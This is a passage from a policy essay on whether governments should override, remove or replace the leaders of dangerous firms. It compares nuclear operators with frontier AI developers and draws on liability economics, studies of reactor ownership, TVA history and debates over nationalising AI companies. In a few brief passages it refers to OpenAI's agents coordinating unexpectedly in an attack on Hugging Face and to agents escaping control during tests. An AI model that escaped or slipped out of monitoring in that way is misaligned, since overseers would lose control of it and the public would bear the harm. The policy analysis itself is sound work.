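These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes due care then pays nothing. If isolation cost $450 million, the owners would still refuse it under strict liability but would accept it under a negligence rule, since both precautions together would cost $850 million, while testing alone would cost $400 million and leave an expected loss of $500 million. If isolation cost $3 billion,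 they would refuse it under either rule.

The gap between a company's expected loss and the harm narrows as the company grows. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably each be worth over $1 trillion once they go public. In the example, a company of that size would expect to lose $10 billion, which is still only a fifth of the harm.

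An accident bad enough to cost $5 trillion might also kill executives and their families, which the calculation leaves out. But fear for one's own life doesn't always stop people from taking such risks. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman points to Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Ackerman finds it nihilistic to keep building such a technology. But a researcher who expects rivals to build it anyway may sincerely believe that his own work lowers the risk.

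A harder objection is that the state can remedy the gap in incentives without replacing a firm's leaders. Shavell considers compulsory insurance, minimum assets, parent-company liability, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties, but does not suggest replacing anyone. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines the two financial requirements more closely. A minimum asset requirement can shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if they can't.

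Neither liability nor insurance would work well for the AI developer. No insurer could pay $5 trillion, and an insurer can check a reactor's backup pump more easily than it can check that a laboratory keeps its monitoring software on. But the state could regulate safety directly instead of choosing the firm's leaders.

### How much leaders matter

In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers who moved from one large American company to another. Some managers invested more, borrowed more or bought more companies wherever they worked, and these differences were related to how well their employers performed.

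However, a company that has decided to expand will hire someone known for expanding, so the board's plan may explain what the new manager does. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in 2013 by studying companies whose chief executives left for reasons such as death or ill health. Those companies' policies changed no more than usual afterwards. If a regulator removes a chief executive, the board may therefore look for someone similar.

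Neither study measured safety. Research on safety culture has, but mostly at lower levels of a firm. In an experiment published in 2002, the psychologist Dov Zohar gave supervisors at a maintenance centre regular feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers. Minor injuries fell, and more workers wore earplugs. Supervisors therefore affected how carefully people worked, but a chief executive is many layers above the shop floor, and catastrophes are too rare for a similar experiment to test a chief executive's effect on them.

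Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the accident at Three Mile Island, doubted that better managers could prevent the worst accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he described systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and in which trouble spreads before anyone understands it. He argued that small failures in such a system will eventually combine, whoever is in charge. Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear power.

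The attack on Hugging Face partly fits Perrow's description. His theory might explain why OpenAI's agents coordinated in a way nobody expected, but it doesn't explain why the company kept testing after its staff noticed the warning signs.

Perrow also thought accidents of this kind were uncommon compared with those that start from an ordinary failure. Even if an accident is inevitable eventually, leaders can affect how soon it is likely to happen. A chief executive who cuts the annual chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% extends the average wait from 50 years to 100. She can do that by slowing the work down, or by refusing to connect one risky system to another.

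Replacing leaders has had mixed results at nuclear plants. At Peach Bottom, many of the same operators worked properly under new managers, but TEPCO still had security failures years after the state replaced its chairman and president. Leaders probably matter a good deal for safety, but the evidence is too limited to estimate how much a particular dismissal would reduce risk.

### Why boards may act too late

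Other shareholders cannot outvote a founder who holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. The directors also depend on such a founder for their seats, so if he is reckless, only the state can remove him against his will.

Good intentions may not last either. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders recall that the founders of both companies feared what firms such as Google and Meta would do with AI. Market incentives then turned their own laboratories into corporate giants that guard investors' future profits. Schneier and Sanders would nationalise the two companies if they failed in the markets, when a government would have most leverage, as it did over General Motors. But their proposal would not cover a dangerous developer that was making plenty of money.

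Boards sometimes remove chief executives, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman and Boeing's did with Dennis Muilenburg. But Altman was soon reinstated, and Boeing's board acted only after two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed. A board that acts only after a disaster offers little protection if the first disaster could be irreversible.

Competition is a different kind of obstacle, and removing a leader does little about it. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to wait six months to run safety tests. A developer that waits alone loses $10 billion of business to the other, but neither loses any if both wait. Each board will want a chief executive who doesn't wait. If a regulator dismisses one of these executives, the board will probably appoint another who makes the same choice for the same reason. An order requiring both companies to wait would solve the problem, and both boards might privately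 welcome it.

### Whether ordinary regulation could do the job

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Two considerations clearly favour rules over liability for frontier AI. A developer could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and victims might struggle to trace a cyber attack to a particular model. Rules for so few companies should also be fairly cheap to administer. But developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours letting them choose their own precautions and making them pay for mistakes.

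*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that using both safety rules and liability is generally better than relying on either alone. Rules fall short because the regulator knows too little, and liability falls short because firms may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. Someone arguing for state power over a firm's leaders therefore has to show that the combination would still fail, not just that fines and technical rules are each weak.

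Technical rules for AI go out of date quickly. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan illustrate this with SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

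Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI developers rather than their models. The rules might cover, for example, any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They compare AI developers to banks, where a lapse in procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later. Regulating the whole company could also address risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as poor vetting of staff, stolen research secrets or the quiet abolition of an internal safety committee.

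They are much less specific about what the company would have to do. They think some disclosure is warranted, and they list further possibilities without endorsing them. A developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, hire independent auditors for its riskiest decisions, or, at most, accept oversight as intensive as nuclear plants receive. They don't propose that officials replace anyone.

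The paper therefore supports the claim that technical rules are weak, but it also offers a way to fix them. Supporters of stronger state powers can reply that a chief risk officer has only as much authority as the board allows. The regulator would need some sanction for leaders who ignored the officer, but it could halt the company's training runs without dismissing anyone.

A regulator that can't write a good testing standard may still be able to recognise a dishonest executive. The FCA did not have to understand Barclays' trading positions to find that Jes Staley had approved a misleading letter. The regulator is less likely to recognise poor judgement, because to show that an executive took an unreasonable risk, it has to know roughly how large the risk was, which is the same knowledge it lacked when it tried to write the standard.

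Formal removal is slow, as the cases against Jes Staley of Barclays and Carrie Tolstedt of Wells Fargo showed. If a developer is about to start a dangerous test, a regulator needs an order that takes effect the same day. Bank regulators can suspend an executive immediately in some cases, but a suspension would prevent the test only if the executive's deputy cancelled it.

A power of removal could discourage safety testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous capability triggers regulation, developers will have a reason not to look for one. A chief executive who could lose her post over a test result would have the same reason. A law could reduce this problem by making concealment a ground for removal and protecting executives who promptly report what they find.

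### Who may put everyone at risk

Even if a private company chose the same level of risk as a careful government would, some people would still object, because nobody outside the company had agreed to it. Perrow made a similar point about dangerous technologies. He thought they raised a question of power as much as of risk, since a few people were imposing dangers on many.

Senator Bernie Sanders applies this idea to AI in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, asking whether a handful of billionaires should determine humanity's future "with virtually no democratic input". Under his plan, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile commentary, the government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions it considered bad for citizens.

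Even Sam Altman has said it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, although he didn't think that very likely (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

Ackerman goes further than Sanders. In his column of 30 October 2026, he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. He doesn't simply accept the industry's warnings. He writes that the public can't see inside the laboratories and so has to wonder whether they are building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both. When some readers thought he wanted a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the issue was "a sovereignty question".

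One of his examples is unfair. He says a draft bill backed by Anthropic would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, but by his own account, 50 is the number above which regulators would block a model's release. Blocking releases above that threshold would not make smaller harms lawful, though he can reasonably argue that the threshold is too high.

Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act, which is a weak basis for confiscation. In Forever Wars' earlier *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he conceded that the act might not allow outright nationalisation, because of the Supreme Court's steel ruling and because the power to requisition property had lapsed. He hoped Congress would restore that power or the government could dictate terms when AI companies asked for rescue. Taking the companies without payment would also conflict with the constitutional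 requirement of just compensation. The Washington Examiner raises this objection to Sanders's plan and puts half the equity of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion.

Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control. *Reason* magazine points to Facebook, which teenagers lost interest in after proposals to treat it as a public utility. The Facebook example is a good reply to people who fear that one company will dominate AI forever, but it doesn't answer the fear of a catastrophe, because customers who leave afterwards can't undo the damage.

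A better objection is that a democracy can consent to a risk without choosing who runs the firm. Legislatures authorise reactors, dams and new medicines by law, and private boards still hire the chief executives. A national government also does not represent everyone at risk. A dangerous model could harm people in Brazil or India, and an American president has no mandate from them. A national government would still be more accountable than a company, since at least some of the people at risk can vote it out, but this only justifies giving a public body a veto.

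In the United States, no public body clearly has that right. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme for sharing new models with the government, and it states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing (Brown (2026), in *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?*). Yet that same month the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, cloud providers, AI laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials apparently improvised the decision together. Officials will intervene when they are frightened enough, even if no law sets out how they should do it. This is a strong practical argument for deciding in advance who can stop a release, and on what evidence.

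### Matching the powers to the premises

The further a power goes, the more the state has to show before using it. Each row of this table adds to what the state must show for the rows above it.

| Power | What the state must show | What it must also assume |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or licence conditions for the company | Outsiders bear the harm, and lawsuits alone won't prevent it | Officials can write workable conditions and check them |
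| Override | The board won't correct the decision in time | Officials know which decision is wrong |
| Removal | The danger comes from this leader, and not just from competition or the technology | A safer successor exists, and the board will appoint that person |
| Displacement or public ownership | The directors or owners are part of the problem | The state can find people to run the firm and won't be tempted by the same profits |

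Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal belongs in the first row, and their argument is strong enough to support it. Sanders wants both an override and a half stake in the companies. The fear of an uncontrolled AI supports the override much better than the stake, which he defends partly with a separate argument that AI was built from everyone's writing and ideas. Ackerman's proposal, in the last row, would get rid of owners who can lose only what they invested, but it also needs the strongest justification.

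The Cairo Review expects Washington to tighten control in stages. The government would first require reporting, then set conditions on training and release, and then bring the laboratories into classified work. It would seriously consider a takeover only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. This is a forecast rather than a recommendation, but the order also makes sense for safety, because reporting requirements give officials some of the knowledge they need to override a decision well.

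Overrides can produce evidence for a removal. An engineer who can show that Eastmere's pipes need inspecting by 1 March has justified an order to inspect them, but not the chief executive's dismissal. If the chief executive then tries to postpone the next two inspections as well, and the regulator has to order each one, it has good reason by the third order to think that she is the problem. If her successor also tries to postpone an inspection, the regulator should look at the company's debts and directors before it dismisses anyone else.

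## The argument against, and the safeguards offered in reply

Overruling or replacing a firm's leaders makes people safer only if officials judge the danger better than those leaders did, and opponents of such powers doubt that officials would. Opponents also expect officials to use the powers for political ends, drive away the staff who understand the technology, and eventually control the technology themselves.

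### Reactors that changed hands

Starting in the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. About half of the country's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers warned that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested whether they did.

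She compared changes at the reactors that got new owners with changes over the same years at those that didn't. Suppose fires fell from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the unsold ones. She would attribute only two of the four avoided fires to the sales, because whatever helped the unsold reactors would presumably have helped the sold ones too. This method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

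In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports that fires, sudden power changes that indicate a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the NRC and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the reactors with new owners. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The same reactors also began producing much more electricity. Hausman suspects that the new owners managed and maintained their plants better because they lost large profits whenever a reactor stopped, while a regulated utility could set prices that covered its costs.

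The improvement itself is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems in research based on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. It is unclear whether the sales made reactors safer, but there is no sign that they made them more dangerous, so officials who had blocked the sales on safety grounds would probably have been wrong.

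That is a fair warning about official judgement, but it doesn't justify leaving owners alone. Hausman's explanation depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She also points out that nobody can directly measure the risk of catastrophe, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs because it has no future profits to protect. Eastmere, which is short of cash, may resemble that owner more than the profitable companies she studied. An AI developer whose agents escape during a test may not lose even a day's sales, so it has less reason to be careful than a company whose reactor stops.

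### Public plants that break the rules

Public owners may be no better than private ones at judging danger. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same American environmental laws, using federal records on about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on about 4,300 larger water utilities from 2010 to 2013. The comparison allowed for differences such as size, local poverty and the state where each facility was located.

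| | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty or warning for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
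| A fine for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A public manager who needs a new filter has to persuade politicians to pay for it, while a private manager can usually raise prices. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the public the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can't credibly threaten to close the hospital. They note that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy.

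The differences are modest. In a typical year about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking air pollution rules, so a 9% higher rate is about one percentage point more. The difference in violations was no longer statistically significant when the sample included every type of facility with reportable air pollution. Public facilities may also face harder conditions, because they often serve places that private companies avoid.

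Davies and Probst report in *Regulating Government* that public bodies account for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act, but that figure means little without knowing what share of major facilities are public. Konisky himself warned against concluding that governments should simply privatise. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports his view that privatisation can reduce accountability and that public agencies might comply better with stronger incentives and more help.

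### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, shut all five of its working reactors in 1985. In March it closed three at Browns Ferry in Alabama. *Fission Stories #44* (Lochbaum, 2011) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had given the plant its worst rating in seven of ten categories. In August the TVA closed the other two, at Sequoyah in Tennessee. The Los Angeles Times reported that consultants had found the TVA lacked the records to prove that all 1,800 safety systems would work in an accident.

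Public ownership had not put experts in charge of the TVA. In *Fortune*, Dumaine (1986) described a board of three presidential appointees: a railroad lawyer, a lawyer close to a powerful senator, and the head of a small electricity wholesaler. Public ownership had not removed the pressure to produce either. When a 1979 safety report asked for more quality control staff at Sequoyah, the chief of quality engineering replied, "Don't do anything that would delay fuel loading."

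In September 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to ask how he would fix its nuclear programme, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on Tennessee Valley Authority* (1991). John Waters, a TVA director, said the head of the NRC also told the board it would have to change the top management. In January 1986 Steven White, a retired admiral who had commanded a submarine fleet, took over the nuclear programme.

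White wanted far more than the federal pay ceiling of $72,500, so the board hired him through an engineering company, Stone & Webster, for $355,200 a year. He gave that company about $10 million of TVA contracts. Congress's audit office concluded that he was in fact a government employee and that his pay broke the rules. White denied this, and said his integrity meant that he had only an apparent conflict of interest, not a real one.

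He also abolished the TVA's independent investigative staff, which he called divisive. Two of its investigators complained that managers had harassed them for raising safety issues, and the Labor Department ruled in their favour.

The repairs took far longer than planned. The first reactor was out of service for 2.7 years. At Browns Ferry, Unit 2 took six years to restart and Unit 1 nearly 22. Lochbaum points out that by 2011 Unit 1 had the worst NRC rating of the country's 104 reactors. The TVA's record counts against public ownership, although Philadelphia Electric, a private company, was also running Peach Bottom badly in the same decade.

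None of this evidence directly tests what happens when a regulator replaces a private firm's leader. Hausman compared different kinds of private owner, and Konisky and Teodoro compared private facilities with public ones. At the TVA, the state already owned the company. A private firm stays private after its leader is removed, so it still has profits to lose and the regulator can still fine or close it. The findings therefore count mainly against state ownership, as at TEPCO, and against conservatorships that last for years. They also mostly concern routine violations and minor events, and a firm can have few of those and still be heading for a disaster.

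### Ministers who want favours

Even officials who judge safety well can misuse a power over managers. Shleifer and Vishny (1994) modelled how politicians and managers bargain over what a firm does. Suppose a minister wants Eastmere to keep 100 unneeded employees because they vote in a marginal district. If the managers control staffing, he has to persuade them, perhaps with a taxpayer-funded subsidy. If he controls staffing, he can insist on the jobs, and the managers may offer him a bribe to relent.

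If politicians and managers could bribe each other without limit, control would affect only who paid whom, and the firm would employ the same number of people either way. In practice bribery is risky and limited, so control also affects how the firm is run. In the model, moving control from politicians to managers usually makes a firm cut waste.

The model was about state firms, but a minister can have this kind of control without owning shares. Shleifer (1995) argued that politicians and officials in Eastern Europe also had too much control over private businesses. Eastmere's chief executive might keep the 100 employees without being asked if a minister could dismiss her on vague safety grounds.

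Such influence is hard to detect. Billon and Gillanders (2015), in *State Ownership and Corruption*, tested a simplified version of the model and found that each extra 1% of state ownership was associated with about $125 less in bribes a year. But a manager with a small claim on the profits has little reason to pay bribes to protect them, so politicians may be interfering just as much even where bribes are lower.

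Supporters of formal powers can reply that politicians already use informal pressure, as President Trump did against Intel's chief executive. A minister with a legal power would at least have to state his grounds. However, he could also privately threaten to use the power, and having it would make his threats more credible.

### What *NRA v. Vullo* forbids

American courts protect firms from some of this pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, pressed insurers to stop doing business with it after a 2018 school shooting in Florida. It said she told executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they helped.

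In May 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by using her power over insurers to punish the group for its advocacy. In 2025 an appeals court nevertheless ruled her personally immune from the claim because earlier cases had not made the law clear enough.

Judges look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the message mentioned consequences, and whether the recipient took it as a threat. Suppose the energy minister telephones Eastmere's chair to demand that the company replace its chief executive. If he wants her out because she criticised his policy in a newspaper, she should be able to rely on *Vullo*, though she would have to prove what he said on a private call. If he wants the job for a friend, she probably can't rely on *Vullo*, even though he is abusing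 his office just as badly.

### Researchers who can leave

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, Hallard (2026) argues that AI laboratories are much harder to take over than steel mills, because the state can't order researchers to keep doing their best work. Hallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a frontier developer, writes that no laboratory has a fixed recipe for a leading model, and that success depends on luck, judgement and knowledge that a few researchers carry in their heads. The government could seize the chips and the files, but the researchers could join a rival, since California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

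He illustrates this with an invented dispute in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals:

1. Staff work fewer late nights and write more memos to protect themselves.
2. Three or four important people leave. The first are probably alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended. They object most to the order and can afford to go.
3. Investors value the company less, and it struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered.
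4. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and closer oversight.
5. More staff and customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

Hallard calls this a thought experiment. Long chains of events are less likely than they seem. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 33% chance of happening.

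His main worry is that the United States would lose its lead, which is a different risk from an accident. The effect on safety depends on who leaves. A company that lost its alignment researchers but kept its computers could become more dangerous, but one that simply fell behind might train less dangerous models, unless its former researchers did the same work elsewhere.

Hallard's researchers also leave because the government is weakening a safeguard. If a regulator removed a chief executive who had ignored her own safety team, that team might be glad to stay. But the regulator couldn't count on the team staying, given how many of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft.

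Hallard adds that as AI takes over more of the research, a laboratory that depended on 200 irreplaceable people might come to depend on 15 executives. Governments have long experience of pressuring executives, so the objection would weaken with time, and the choice of those 15 people would matter more. There would also be fewer employees left to refuse a dangerous order from the company or the state.

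### A government in possession of the technology

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects both to outright state ownership of AI companies, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and to "soft" versions such as public stakes and profit-sharing. In his view, each would replace competition with political decisions about which companies deserve support, which technical approaches they should pursue and which uses of AI are acceptable. He thinks this threatens free speech as well as innovation. He prefers broad taxes or regulations that apply generally.

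David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, has said that the risk of AI is less like *The Terminator* than like George Orwell's *1984*. He means that people in power could use AI to monitor citizens and control what they are told is true.

This concern is serious because a government already has police, soldiers and the power to tax. A company that misuses its technology still has to answer to courts and regulators, but a government may control some of the people who are supposed to stop it from doing the same. Officials have already sought uses of AI that a developer refused to allow, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was partly about surveillance of Americans. However, a private chief executive with a very powerful model might also face few checks.

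The objection applies much more to seizing a model than to halting a dangerous test, because only seizure gives officials a model they could use. A law could authorise the halt and forbid any agency to copy or run the model being tested. That would address most of Sacks's fear, although Thierer could still object that officials would be choosing which technologies survive.

### Staff who hide mistakes

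Penalties for individuals can make a firm less safe by discouraging people from reporting mistakes. An engineer who discovers that her department skipped a test may keep quiet if a report could end her manager's career, or her own. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing teams, Amy Edmondson found that teams with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses felt safer admitting them. A regulator that judged leaders by reported errors could have removed the better ones.

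But people hide problems even when no regulator threatens them. At Watts Bar, a TVA plant under construction, an outside inspector refused in 1984 to approve pipes because nobody had tested their welds. Dumaine reports that TVA managers complained to the inspector's employer, and that the inspector eventually signed, adding a note that his supervisor had directed him to. A new penalty could add to such pressure, though a regulator able to punish the managers might reduce it.

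Aviation offers a workable compromise. Pilots and others can report safety problems confidentially to NASA. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A law that protects people at AI developers who report problems promptly could similarly cover honest mistakes but not a chief executive's decision to ignore a warning.

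### Six safeguards

Several safeguards could answer these objections, and versions of each already exist.

| Safeguard | Objection it mainly answers | A version in existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Officials may judge badly or act for political reasons | The capital test for putting Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac into receivership |
| Independent decision-maker | Officials may act for political reasons, or go easy on the state's own firms | The Dutch court that suspended Nexperia's chief executive |
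| Prompt hearing | Officials may have the facts wrong | The hearing that a bank regulator normally holds 30 to 60 days after its notice |
| Court review | Officials may exceed their powers | A banker's 30 days to appeal against a ban |
| Time limit | The state may keep control of the technology | The one-year limit on the Dutch minister's order |
| Qualified successor | Staff and their knowledge may leave | Regulators' power to block an unsuitable executive at a troubled American bank |

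For an AI developer, a trigger for state intervention that outsiders can verify might be losing control of an agent and then resuming the same test before an independent examiner had confirmed the repair. The trigger would also need to cover turning off the monitoring software, because otherwise a company could avoid intervention by not monitoring its agents.

Independence is hard to guarantee in the United States. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said he was given no cause. A safety agency could still investigate and bring the case, but it would be safer to have a judge with a permanent post decide it. The judge would know less about AI than the agency, so she might need her own technical expert.

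### Acting before the hearing

Speed and due process conflict most when the danger is immediate, such as when a test could end before a hearing can be held. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) warns that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, although it is discussing the approval of models, not the replacement of leaders.

Officials have to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of a mistaken order. Suppose *p* is the chance that they are right about the danger. If they are right, each day of waiting causes an expected harm of *h*. If they are wrong, each day their order is in force causes a harm of *c*. Acting before the hearing is better when *ph* is greater than *(1 − p)c*.

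Suppose *h* is $100 million a day. Halting one test might cost the company $10 million a day, so officials should halt it before a hearing if they are more than about 9% sure. Dismissing the chief executive might cost $200 million a day if researchers leave with her, so officials would need to be about 67% sure to do that before a hearing, and surer still if her deputy might run the test anyway. These invented figures illustrate why officials can reasonably override a company's decision before a hearing but should usually hold one before removing an executive.

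The Supreme Court has allowed some suspensions before a hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it upheld a law under which the FDIC had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The court gave weight to the indictment because an independent body had already found grounds for the charge.

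A safety agency that wanted to suspend an AI executive would seldom have an indictment to serve as a check on its decision. A judge could provide a similar check by reviewing the agency's evidence within hours, as judges do for search warrants. A full hearing would follow, and the suspension would lapse if the agency missed the hearing deadline.

Due process also depends on what a person or company stands to lose. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define what a laboratory is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A chief executive already in office could lose a job that a candidate awaiting approval does not yet have. A legislature worried about slow removals therefore has some reason to vet leaders more carefully before they start.

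Court review needs deadlines as well. David Geisen, the Davis-Besse engineer, had already served most of his five-year ban when the NRC's licensing board set it aside. A judge can't restore the months a removed chief executive has lost, and reinstating her may be impractical if the company has reorganised under someone else. Compensation for wrongful removal would help her and, if it came out of the agency's budget, would also make officials think harder about their evidence.

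### End dates and successors

A short time limit can expire before anyone has fixed the problem. For example, a one-year limit would have run out before the TVA restarted any of its reactors. But extensions can become routine. In Russia around 1999, outside managers of insolvent firms often stayed far beyond the legal limit. A better rule would return control to the firm on a fixed date unless the agency proved to a judge, with new evidence, that the danger remained.

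A state should also know who will take over before it removes anyone. The TVA found an experienced outsider, but only by working around federal pay rules, and he then hired companies he had worked for. A legislature could set a realistic salary in advance and bar the new leader from awarding contracts to former employers. That ban would rule out some useful suppliers in a small industry, so an independent official might need to approve exceptions.

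An insider is more likely to keep the staff. At Eastmere, the head of maintenance knows the reactor and objected in writing to the delay, but he has never run a company. The equivalent at an AI developer might be a senior safety researcher who had warned against a test. If Hallard is right, such people would be among the first to leave, so the agency would need to ask them to stay before it announced anything.
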